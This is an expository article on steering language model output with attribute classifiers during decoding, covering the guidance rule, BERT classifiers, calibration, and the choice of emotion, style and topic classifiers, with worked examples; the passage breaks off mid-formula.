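# Steering a language model with attribute classifiers during decoding

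## What classifier guidance does to a language model

Classifier guidance controls what a language model writes without retraining the model. A second, usually much smaller model, the attribute classifier, estimates the probability that a text has some property (the attribute), such as expressing joy, being formal, being about politics or being toxic. As the language model (the generator) produces text, a program combines the classifier's estimates with the generator's own probabilities for the next word. Words that lead towards the attribute become more likely, or less likely if the aim is to avoid it. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the wider field, requires of any such method that the text meet the specified condition and that it stay fluent, helpful and varied. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting both requirements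 at once.

### Writing one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the prefix, the generator computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits and can be any real number. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

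$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it.

Decoding is the step that picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives generic, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. This fixes the problem but produces some weird sentences, because the vocabulary holds so many odd tokens that they turn up fairly often, even though each one is very unlikely. One remedy is to divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

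The other common remedies exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that a fixed *k* is too small when many continuations are reasonable and too large when only one or two are. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so the size of the set varies with the context. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, puts the usual size between one and a thousand tokens.

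### The guidance rule

Guidance changes the probabilities before the draw. If *a* stands for the attribute, the central rule is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; p(a \mid x_{\le i})^{\alpha}$$

The first factor on the right is the generator's ordinary probability for a candidate token. The second is the classifier's probability for the attribute, given the prefix followed by that candidate. The sign ∝ means the program multiplies the two for every candidate and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. The exponent α is the guidance strength. At α = 0 the second factor is always 1, so the generator's probabilities don't change.

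With α = 1 the rule follows from Bayes' rule in two steps. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{p(x_i, a \mid x_{<i})}{p(a \mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the chance that the next token is $x_i$ *and* the text has the attribute. It splits into the chance of the token times the chance of the attribute once the token is there:

$$p(x_i, a \mid x_{<i}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; p(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

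The denominator does not contain $x_i$, so it is the same for every candidate. Dropping it leaves the rule and does not change the probabilities after rescaling.

In this example with invented numbers, the prefix is "The soup was", the attribute is joy, and only three tokens are possible.

| Candidate token | Generator alone (α = 0) | Classifier's probability of joy | Guided, α = 1 | Guided, α = 2 |
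|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| wonderful | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

At α = 1 the three products are 0.20, 0.03 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.41, is the denominator that the derivation dropped. It is the probability that the unguided generator produces a joyful text from this prefix. "Fine" still leads slightly because the generator gave it a much higher probability. At α = 2 "wonderful" is twice as likely as "fine". In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which is equivalent and avoids very small numbers. To avoid an attribute such as toxicity, the program can use one minus the classifier's probability, or a negative α.

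In the derivation, *a* is a property of the finished text, so $p(a \mid x_{\le i})$ has to be a forecast of how likely the complete text is to have the attribute, given only its opening. If these forecasts were perfect, the individual steps would combine correctly. Each step multiplies the generator's probability by $p(a \mid x_{\le i}) / p(a \mid x_{<i})$, and over a whole text $X$ the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $p(X)\,p(a \mid X)/p(a)$, which is Bayes' rule for the whole text. A classifier trained on unfinished text to make this forecast is a prefix classifier. Most classifiers available for download are whole-text classifiers, trained only on complete texts, so using one in the rule is an approximation even at α = 1.

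The exact derivation no longer holds when α is not 1. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which builds on the Bayes factorisation, notes that scaling the classifier's output would be trivial but leaves it unscaled to keep the derivation exact. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) includes the exponent in the rule and reports that the strength setting is crucial. α is therefore best treated as an engineering control for which only the value 1 has a principled justification.

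### BERT as the classifier

A common starting point for an attribute classifier is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Like most generators, BERT is a transformer, a network that computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token from that token and others around it. In a generator such as GPT, each hidden state depends only on the token itself and those to its left, while in BERT it also depends on the tokens to its right.

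That rules out the usual training task, because a network that can see the next word can trivially predict it. Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them from the context. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask marker, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged, because the marker would never appear in later use. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

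Turning BERT into a classifier takes one extra layer. Every input begins with a special marker, whose final hidden state (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT) serves as a summary of the text. The new layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label, and a softmax turns the results into label probabilities. Two labels require only 1,536 new weights. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts all of BERT's 110 million weights along with the new ones. Devlin and colleagues report that reproducing any of their results takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud chips.

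The BERT paper's comparison with OpenAI's first GPT gives some idea of how much attending in both directions helps on complete text. The smaller BERT and GPT have nearly the same architecture apart from the direction of attention. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, BERT scored 93.5% and GPT 91.3%. Their averages over a set of language tasks were 79.6 and 75.1. The training tasks also differed, so the direction of attention may not explain the whole gap.

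BERT is less suited to unfinished text because it was trained to use context on both sides of a word, and the right-hand context does not exist yet. "The film was not" might continue "worth the ticket" or "the disaster I had feared", but a whole-text classifier scores the fragment as if it were a complete review. BERT also has to process the whole prefix again after each new token, because every new token changes every hidden state. In a left-to-right model, earlier hidden states stay the same, so a program can store and reuse them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe models of the BERT family as tools for interpreting text, not for generating it. However, these models are small enough that a classifier can run many times with the computation a big generator uses for one step. XLM-RoBERTa, one of the larger ones, has about 550 million parameters, compared with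 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.

### Where the classifier acts, and what stays frozen

A classifier can act at three points in generation. It can reweight the next-token probabilities, which requires the generator's output scores but no access to its internal workings. It can also act earlier, on the hidden states. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, PPLM, which uses gradients from the classifier to shift the generator's internal vectors before it computes the next token. Finally, the classifier can rank or filter complete drafts after the generator has written several. This suits a whole-text classifier well, because it was trained on complete texts. But if one draft in a hundred has the attribute by chance, the generator has to write a hundred on average to get one, and the method quickly becomes impractical with rarer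 attributes or longer texts.

In all three cases the generator can stay frozen, meaning that none of its weights change. It can also be lightly tuned, meaning that developers train only a small added or selected part of it. The best-known example is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ (*d* by *r*) and $A$ (*r* by *k*), so that an input *x* yields

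$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and *r* can be very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries; with *r* = 4, $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the stored weights for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Afterwards, developers can add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that generation is no slower. Hu and colleagues also use α for a constant that scales $BA$, which is unrelated to guidance strength. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes the growth of the literature on the method as exponential.

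Setting α = 0 switches guidance off, which restores the original model exactly if the generator was frozen. If the generator was lightly tuned, the result is the tuned model, whose behavior may already differ from the original's.

### Accuracy, F1 and calibration

The guidance rule uses the classifier's probabilities without checking them, so any error in them affects the token probabilities. The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly, but accuracy is nearly useless for rare attributes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier flags 150 comments, of which 60 are toxic. It has 60 true positives (TP), 90 false positives (FP), 40 false negatives (FN, the toxic comments it missed) and 9,810 true negatives. Its accuracy is 98.7%, which is lower than the 99% a program would score by never flagging anything.

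Precision and recall expose the problem. *Text Classification* (2026), a set of university course notes, defines them for each class as

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 60 of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

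$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

In the example it is 0.48, and the program that never flags anything has a recall of zero. When there are many classes, such as a list of emotions, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

All of these measures look only at the final label. Guidance uses the probability itself, which makes calibration at least as important. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: in the example given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the shortfall they sort *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the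 gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. Their preferred fix, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's logits by a single constant fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy.

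Calibration affects how strongly the classifier steers the model. If the correct attribute probabilities for two candidate tokens are 0.7 and 0.3, a calibrated classifier at α = 1 favours the first by a factor of 2.3. An overconfident classifier that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 produces the same labels, and so has the same accuracy and F1, but it favours the first token by a factor of 99. The calibrated classifier would need an α above 5 to favour that token as strongly. A classifier that is well calibrated on complete texts may still be poorly calibrated on prefixes, because recalibration assumes that the held-out data resemble the data in use.

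### From weighted decoding to guided decoding

Adding an outside score to next-token scores predates today's large models. Dathathri and colleagues trace this "weighted decoding" to Ghazvininejad and colleagues in 2017, who used lists of words, and Holtzman and colleagues in 2018, who used trained discriminators. It had a poor reputation, and See and colleagues reported in 2019 that it often made text less fluent and coherent. The main alternative was to train the attribute into the generator. CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters, was trained from scratch with more than 50 control codes, which gave good results but fixed the list of attributes in advance.

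Later in 2019, PPLM showed that a tiny classifier could steer GPT-2 by adjusting its hidden states, without changing its weights. FUDGE (2021) went back to adjusting the output probabilities, with a classifier that predicts the attribute of the completed text instead of scoring the words so far. GeDi (2020) and DExperts (2021) also reweight those probabilities, but with small language models trained on the attribute instead of an ordinary classifier. Sitdikov and colleagues returned to ordinary classifiers in 2022. Most of these experiments used generators of roughly GPT-2's size. PPLM's had 345 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the largest Llama 3, so most of the early results come from small models that often wrote badly even without guidance.

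By 2026, classifier guidance had become one branch of a larger family of methods. Wang and colleagues define guided decoding as any method in which a guidance function adjusts the model's next-token distribution to meet a condition, and they divide it into classifier-guided and heuristic-guided methods. Their classifier-guided branch starts with PPLM and extends to reward models, which score how good a text is, and to safety experts that guard against attempts to extract harmful answers. They place FUDGE in the heuristic branch, next to search and lookahead methods, although its central component is a binary classifier. The boundary is blurred because a classifier that predicts how an unfinished text will turn out does much the same thing as the value functions that guide a search.

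## Choosing emotion, style and tone classifiers

Guided decoding favours text that the classifier scores highly, so the choice of classifier in effect defines the attribute. Emotion, style and tone have no agreed definitions to check the classifier against, because people often label the same text differently.

Emotion labels name a feeling the writer expresses, such as joy or fear, while sentiment labels record only whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Style is how a text is worded, and its best-known example is formality. Tone is the writer's attitude towards the reader, such as politeness. The invented email line "I would be grateful if you could finally answer my question" has negative sentiment, expresses annoyance, and is formal in style and polite in tone, at least on the surface. An emotion classifier that relies on individual words might well label it gratitude. The labels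 also tend to occur together, so steering towards politeness will probably add some gratitude, and steering towards anger will probably make the text less formal.

### How far people agree on emotions

The GoEmotions dataset (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a common starting point for emotion classifiers. It contains 58,009 short English comments from Reddit. For each comment, raters marked which of 27 emotions the writer expressed, or chose "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the three agreed. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and they saw each comment without its thread. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

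Raw agreement is misleading for rare labels, because two raters who hardly ever use a label agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of comments on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two raters each mark 20 of 1,000 comments as grief, but only 5 comments get the label from both. The raters agree on 97% of the comments, mostly because neither marked them. They would agree on 96.1% by chance, so kappa is only 0.23.

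Demszky and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the data, after dropping every label that only one rater had chosen. Their classifier has a separate output for each emotion, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1 and guidance can use any one of them. The table shows some of their results.

| Emotion | Kappa between raters | BERT precision | BERT recall | BERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gratitude | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
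| love | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| fear | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| joy | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| anger | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| annoyance | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| relief | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| grief | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BERT's macro-F1 over all 28 labels was 0.46, but it scored higher on gratitude and lower on grief. It did best on emotions with obvious markers, such as "thanks" for gratitude, and raters also agreed most on those. Grief is hard to agree on and rare, with admiration appearing 30 times as often. BERT tended to confuse rare emotions with more common, related ones, such as grief with sadness and nervousness with fear. The results for joy matter more for guidance because joy is a likely target. Six in ten of the comments that BERT flagged as joyful had no joy label, so a generator guided by this classifier may produce text that expresses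 related emotions instead.

Merging the labels into six broad emotions plus neutral raised macro-F1 to 0.64, and "joy" reached 0.82. Part of the gain comes from the task being easier, because "joy" in that grouping covers every positive emotion, including desire, relief and pride. On the full set of labels, progress has been slow. *Emo Pillars* (2025) lists BERT-based models at 0.48 in 2021 and 0.52 in 2024, and reports 0.54 for its own.

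### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Some GoEmotions labels are wrong. In 2022 Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, had its own workers check 1,000 random comments, and they found strong errors in 308 (31%). For example, "hell yeah my brother" was labelled as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. Surge AI blames missing context and the original raters' unfamiliarity with American slang, politics and sarcasm. The examples are convincing, but 31% is a rough figure because the company has a commercial interest in finding bad labels and its workers judged existing labels instead of labelling blind.

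Many of these errors are systematic, which makes them worse for guidance than random errors. If swearing is usually labelled as anger in the training data, guidance towards joy will suppress cheerful swearing, and guidance towards anger may produce little but swearing. Toxicity classifiers have a related problem with words for social groups.

Other disagreements are legitimate. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a label reasonable if a person who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. To find unreasonable labels, they put a text and its label into a language model's prompt as a worked example, then asked the model to label the same text. The model only has to copy the label, so a failure to copy suggests that the label is badly wrong, and the model's own answer can replace it. On GoEmotions, with the labels pooled into seven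 groups, models copied individual raters' labels more often than labels merged across raters, so some of the apparent noise comes from merging.

Cleaning the labels has not yet produced much better classifiers. When Chochlakis and colleagues corrected the whole dataset, the micro-F1 of a BERT-based classifier rose from 0.652 to 0.653. (Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before computing F1, so common classes dominate it.) Correcting only the training texts lowered it to 0.642. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to revise suspicious training labels in three emotion datasets and found no consistent improvement, although they changed only 62 texts. Neither result shows that the labels are fine, because a classifier that avoids label errors won't score higher if the test labels contain the same errors.

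Two other approaches deal with the causes more directly. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) describes using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find comments that lack context and write the missing context. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) treats the raters' individual answers as a distribution. If two of five raters chose joy, the target is 0.4 instead of a yes or no. This seems well suited to guidance, which uses the classifier's probabilities.

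### Sentiment, formality and politeness

Sentiment is easier to classify than emotion. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) lists accuracies for the large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT. The models reach 94% to 95% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 90% to 96% on SST-2, but 84% and 88% on an emotion benchmark with several classes.

The high sentiment scores partly reflect how researchers built the tests. IMDB takes its labels from reviewers' star ratings and leaves out middling reviews, and SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences. GoEmotions keeps such cases, and when Demszky and colleagues grouped its labels by sentiment, BERT's F1 was 0.82 for positive comments, 0.70 for negative, 0.67 for neutral and 0.60 for ambiguous ones such as surprise. Generated text will include many neutral sentences, so the lower figures are probably the better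 guide.

The usual dataset for formality is GYAFC, which Rao and Tetreault released in 2018. It has about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences, which crowd workers produced by rewriting sentences from Yahoo Answers posts. FUDGE trained its formality classifier on it. The labels come from the instruction to rewrite, so GYAFC, unlike GoEmotions, has no kappa for them. The two sentences in a pair mean roughly the same, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic, but it can still use capital letters, punctuation and spelled-out contractions. A generator guided by such a classifier may therefore produce tidier text that is no more formal.

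The Stanford Politeness Corpus (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2013) covers one aspect of tone. It contains more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, each scored for politeness by five crowd workers. The researchers used only the most and least polite quarters of the requests for their classifiers. Accuracy on those quarters is weak evidence of accuracy on the middle half, where a language model's ordinary sentences are likely to fall.

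### Rare classes behind a good average

A good micro-F1 can hide a classifier's complete failure on some emotions. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (October 2026) fine-tuned nine BERT-type models using 1,090 sentences from reviews of 257 apps. Five people had labelled the sentences with eight emotions and "neutral". Joy occurs 371 times, anger 27 times and fear 24 times. Among the models that used a single network for all labels, RoBERTa-large did best, with a micro-F1 of 0.697. Its F1 was 0.80 for joy but zero for fear, anger and surprise, which it never predicted. It usually labelled sentences expressing these three emotions as sadness, including "I hate telegram". Its macro-F1 of 0.387 reflects these failures better because it gives every label equal weight.

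A classifier's probabilities for a class may still be useful even if its F1 is zero. A label counted as predicted if its probability reached 0.5, or if it was the most probable label and none reached 0.5. Motger and colleagues suspect that poor calibration kept some correct labels below the cut-off. AUROC is a better check for guidance because it needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random text with the attribute gets a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibration may fix a class with zero F1 and a high AUROC, but a class with an AUROC near 0.5 is useless for steering.

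Motger and colleagues tried several remedies for rare classes:

- Training a separate BERT classifier for each emotion gave a macro-F1 of 0.450 and left no emotion completely undetected.
- Making errors on rare emotions cost more during training was unreliable. One common weighting lowered RoBERTa's macro-F1 to 0.303, because the model then predicted far too many labels.
- Adding 100 synthetic reviews per emotion, written by Claude Opus 4.6, raised it to 0.560. Combined with the same weighting that had failed alone, it reached 0.591.

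In that last setting, F1 rose from zero to 0.50 for anger, 0.41 for fear and 0.35 for surprise, and did not fall for common emotions. These scores are imprecise because there were 24 to 54 real examples of each of the three emotions, but the classifier clearly went from never detecting them to sometimes detecting them. Three of the researchers labelled 100 of the synthetic reviews without seeing the intended emotion, and the intended labels scored an F1 of 0.945 against their majority vote.

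### The same label in another domain

Few developers have labelled data from the domain their generator will write in, so they use a classifier trained on text from another domain. To test how this affects the labels, Öhman and Koufakou trained one RoBERTa network with separate outputs for GoEmotions, XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts), and ran all the outputs on the same texts. On 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output for fear flagged 71% as fearful and the GoEmotions output flagged 8%, but the two ranked the texts in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.90).

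Much of that gap comes from how common each label was in training. It changes the strength of guidance even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the correct fear probabilities for two candidate tokens are 0.8 and 0.5. At α = 1, a calibrated classifier favours the first by a factor of 1.6. A classifier that multiplies all the odds by 20 outputs 0.99 and 0.95, so the factor is only 1.04 and it barely steers. One that divides the odds by 20 outputs 0.17 and 0.05, and the factor is 3.5. A value of α that works with one fear classifier can be far too weak or too strong with another.

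Recalibration can repair this kind of mismatch. The simplest version fits a constant on labelled texts from the new domain and adds it to the classifier's logit. Öhman and Koufakou measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Classifiers moved to a new dataset had an error 0.112 higher than classifiers trained there, and the constant cut this gap to 0.031. About 50 random examples were nearly enough for XED. GoEmotions needed more, because a small random sample often contained no example of a rare emotion. A method that estimates the shift without labels slightly increased the error.

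A constant cannot correct a wrong ranking, however. The XED and BRIGHTER outputs for surprise had a rank correlation of only 0.33 on BRIGHTER texts. One classifier ranked the sentence "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won." near the 77th percentile for surprise, and the other ranked it near the 5th. Separately trained surprise classifiers had an AUROC of 0.88 on BRIGHTER texts when trained on BRIGHTER, and about 0.65 when trained on either of the other two datasets. High rank agreement between two classifiers also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well on another dataset. In 15 of the 23 comparisons with high agreement, the transferred classifier still lost at least half of its ability to separate texts with the emotion from texts without it.

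### Prompted language models and probes

A large language model can also classify a text if the prompt explains the labels. On the app reviews, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.642 with examples in its prompt, higher than GPT-5.2 (0.577) and every fine-tuned model. The best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.526, and the smallest, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.361.

Most of these models are too slow to guide decoding. Motger and colleagues measured 1.21 seconds per sentence for Gemini and about 1 millisecond for RoBERTa-large. Scoring 50 candidate tokens at each of 100 steps requires 5,000 classifications, which would take about 5 seconds with RoBERTa-large and 100 minutes with Gemini. Prompted models are better suited to producing training examples or evaluating finished text.

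A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen language model. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the best reached 87.7% accuracy on the emotion benchmark. That matches DeBERTa's 87.65% and beats RoBERTa's 84.2%, though those two figures come from an earlier paper. Prompting the same Llama model reached 56% at best. Probes are also attractive for guidance because they can reuse computation the generator has already done.

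The advantage of probes over prompting shrinks in larger models. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) compared the two methods at sorting text into seven emotion classes. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 51% when prompted and 72% with a probe, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 79% and 81%. Another Qwen3 model supplied the labels, so these scores measure agreement with a related model, not people. Anger and disgust were nearly inseparable in every model whose results the paper plots, so a probe may be no better than BERT at telling similar emotions apart.

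### Emotion without emotion words

Since classifiers do best on emotions with obvious markers, they may be detecting little besides those markers. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, March 2026) tested this with 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. One shows grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Probes on six Llama and Gemma models separated these scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of essentially 1. As a control, Keeman wrote 24 equally detailed neutral scenes, and the probe gave them an average emotion probability of 0.04.

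Telling eight emotions apart was harder. AUROC fell from about 1.00 on ordinary emotional text to between 0.93 and 0.99 on the scenes, with the biggest drops in the smallest models. Probes trained on ordinary text and tested on the scenes did worse still, at 0.81 to 0.94. This is the more realistic comparison for guidance, because most emotion datasets are full of emotion words. Keeman wrote all the scenes alone and did not test BERT-type classifiers, which are smaller than any of the six models and so may well show larger drops.

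### A test to run before generating anything

Published scores can narrow the choice, but only labelled texts from the target domain can show whether a classifier works there. The best source of texts is the unguided generator, given the intended prompts, because the classifier will have to score that generator's writing. Two people should label the texts independently. If their kappa for an emotion is near zero, the emotion's definition should be revised before any classifier is tested against it.

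Suppose people have labelled 200 texts for a customer-service assistant and settled their disagreements. The numbers are invented. Rows show the people's labels and columns show the classifier's.

| | joy | sadness | anger | neutral | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **joy** | 48 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 0.80 |
| **sadness** | 1 | 40 | 1 | 8 | 50 | 0.80 |
| **anger** | 1 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 0.10 |
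| **neutral** | 10 | 5 | 1 | 54 | 70 | 0.77 |
| **Precision** | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 | | |

The classifier has an accuracy of 72% and a macro-F1 of 0.61, but its F1 for anger is only 0.17, and it labelled 13 of the 20 angry texts as sadness. It could guide text towards joy, but not towards or away from anger, and guidance towards sadness might produce angry text. With only 20 angry texts, the true recall for anger could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%, so it is worth collecting more. These added texts should stay out of the calibration check because they change how common each emotion is.

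The calibration check compares the classifier's probabilities for joy with the share of texts that people labelled joyful:

| Classifier's probability of joy | Texts | Average probability | Share labelled joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 140 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| above 0.9 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The expected calibration error is only 0.03 because most texts are easy cases with low probabilities, but the classifier is overconfident above 0.5. A remedy is to fit a temperature or a single added constant on half the texts and repeat the check on the other half. With only 40 texts above 0.9, the true share in that row could be between about 0.77 and 0.96, so more elaborate corrections would mostly fit noise.

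A useful final check is to run the classifier on about twenty extra texts that express joy without words like "happy" or "glad". If it misses most of them, guidance will probably do little more than add such words to the text.

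## Choosing topic and toxicity classifiers

People rarely disagree about whether an article is about football, and toxicity is usually a yes-or-no label with huge labelled datasets, so both topic and toxicity look easier to classify than emotion or tone. Published scores for both are high, but many of the test texts contain words that give the answer away. A classifier can score well on these texts and still mistake a mention of a subject for the text's topic, or rude words for abuse.

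### News categories as topic labels

AG News is a standard dataset for topic classifiers. Zhang and LeCun built it in *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) from a collection of 496,835 news articles from more than 2,000 sources. They took the four largest categories (world, sports, business and science/technology) and drew 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts from each. Each text is a headline and a short description, labeled with the article's existing category in the collection.

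Their simplest baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each of the 5,000 most frequent words occurs and ignores word order. It labelled 86.7% of the AG News test texts correctly, almost as many as their best neural network (87.2%). *End-to-End Multi-View Networks for Text Classification* (2017) describes a later bag-of-words network that beat several very deep convolutional networks on the same data. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), Sun, Qiu and colleagues reached 94.75% with the smaller version of BERT and 95.3% with the larger one after extra pre-training on the task's own texts. So context helps, but a program can classify most AG News texts correctly by counting words.

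The classifier also has to divide its probability among world, sports, business and science/technology for every text, even a recipe. A high probability of sports only means that the text resembles sports news more than it resembles the other three kinds. For guidance it is safer to add an "other" class to the training data, ideally with texts from the unguided generator. If the wanted topic has no training data, *GeDi* is an alternative. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained its small guiding language model on only four topics and could then steer towards new ones from a keyword.

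### Mentioning a topic and being about it

A BERT classifier's remaining errors on AG News are far from random. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, studied one with 93% accuracy, which made 475 errors on the test set. They estimated how much each training example had affected each test prediction, then grouped test texts that the same training examples had affected in similar ways. Nine groups with 452 texts between them had an accuracy of only 3%, so they contained over 90% of all the errors. (Some of this concentration is built in, because the method tends to group texts with the same label and the same prediction.)

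In one group, the classifier had labelled all 45 business stories as world news. They included a British supermarket's sales figures, a Nigerian claim against Shell and a strike threat by cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest the classifier treats any country name as a sign of world news. In another group of 139 texts, nearly all were labelled science/technology, but the classifier chose business. They included a report on Intel's quarterly profits, and the labels may be wrong. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) also found the most confusion between these two categories, and gives Google's share offering as an example. Such a story is about both business and technology, but it can have only one label.

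The country-name rule is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) lists the mere occurrence of a concept as one type of shortcut. Classifiers pick up shortcuts from very few examples. In an experiment in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), certain actors' names appeared almost only in positive or almost only in negative film reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier mislabelled every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite sentiment. Topic words appear in much more than 1% of news articles.

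High benchmark accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut that also works on the test set. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (September 2026) showed an extreme case in which the subject field of a widely used fake-news corpus predicts the label perfectly without any article text. With duplicates and source tags removed, a simple text-only classifier still had an F1 of about 0.98, because the real and fake articles differ in style throughout. AG News may have a milder version of this problem, since all its texts are news summaries, unlike a chatbot's answers.

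A small set of contrasting texts is a better test. Some should use a topic's words but be about something else ("The minister dropped the ball on tax reform and scored an own goal"), and others should be about the topic but avoid its usual words ("She cleared two metres at the third attempt and burst into tears"). A classifier that labels these texts by their vocabulary will steer the language model toward the topic's usual words, whether or not the output is about the topic.

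### Word lists and trained classifiers

If vocabulary is all that matters, a developer may not need BERT. PPLM used plain word lists for its topics. A trained bag-of-words classifier is a refinement of this, in which each word has a learned weight. For one topic against everything else, its logit is

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j n_j$$

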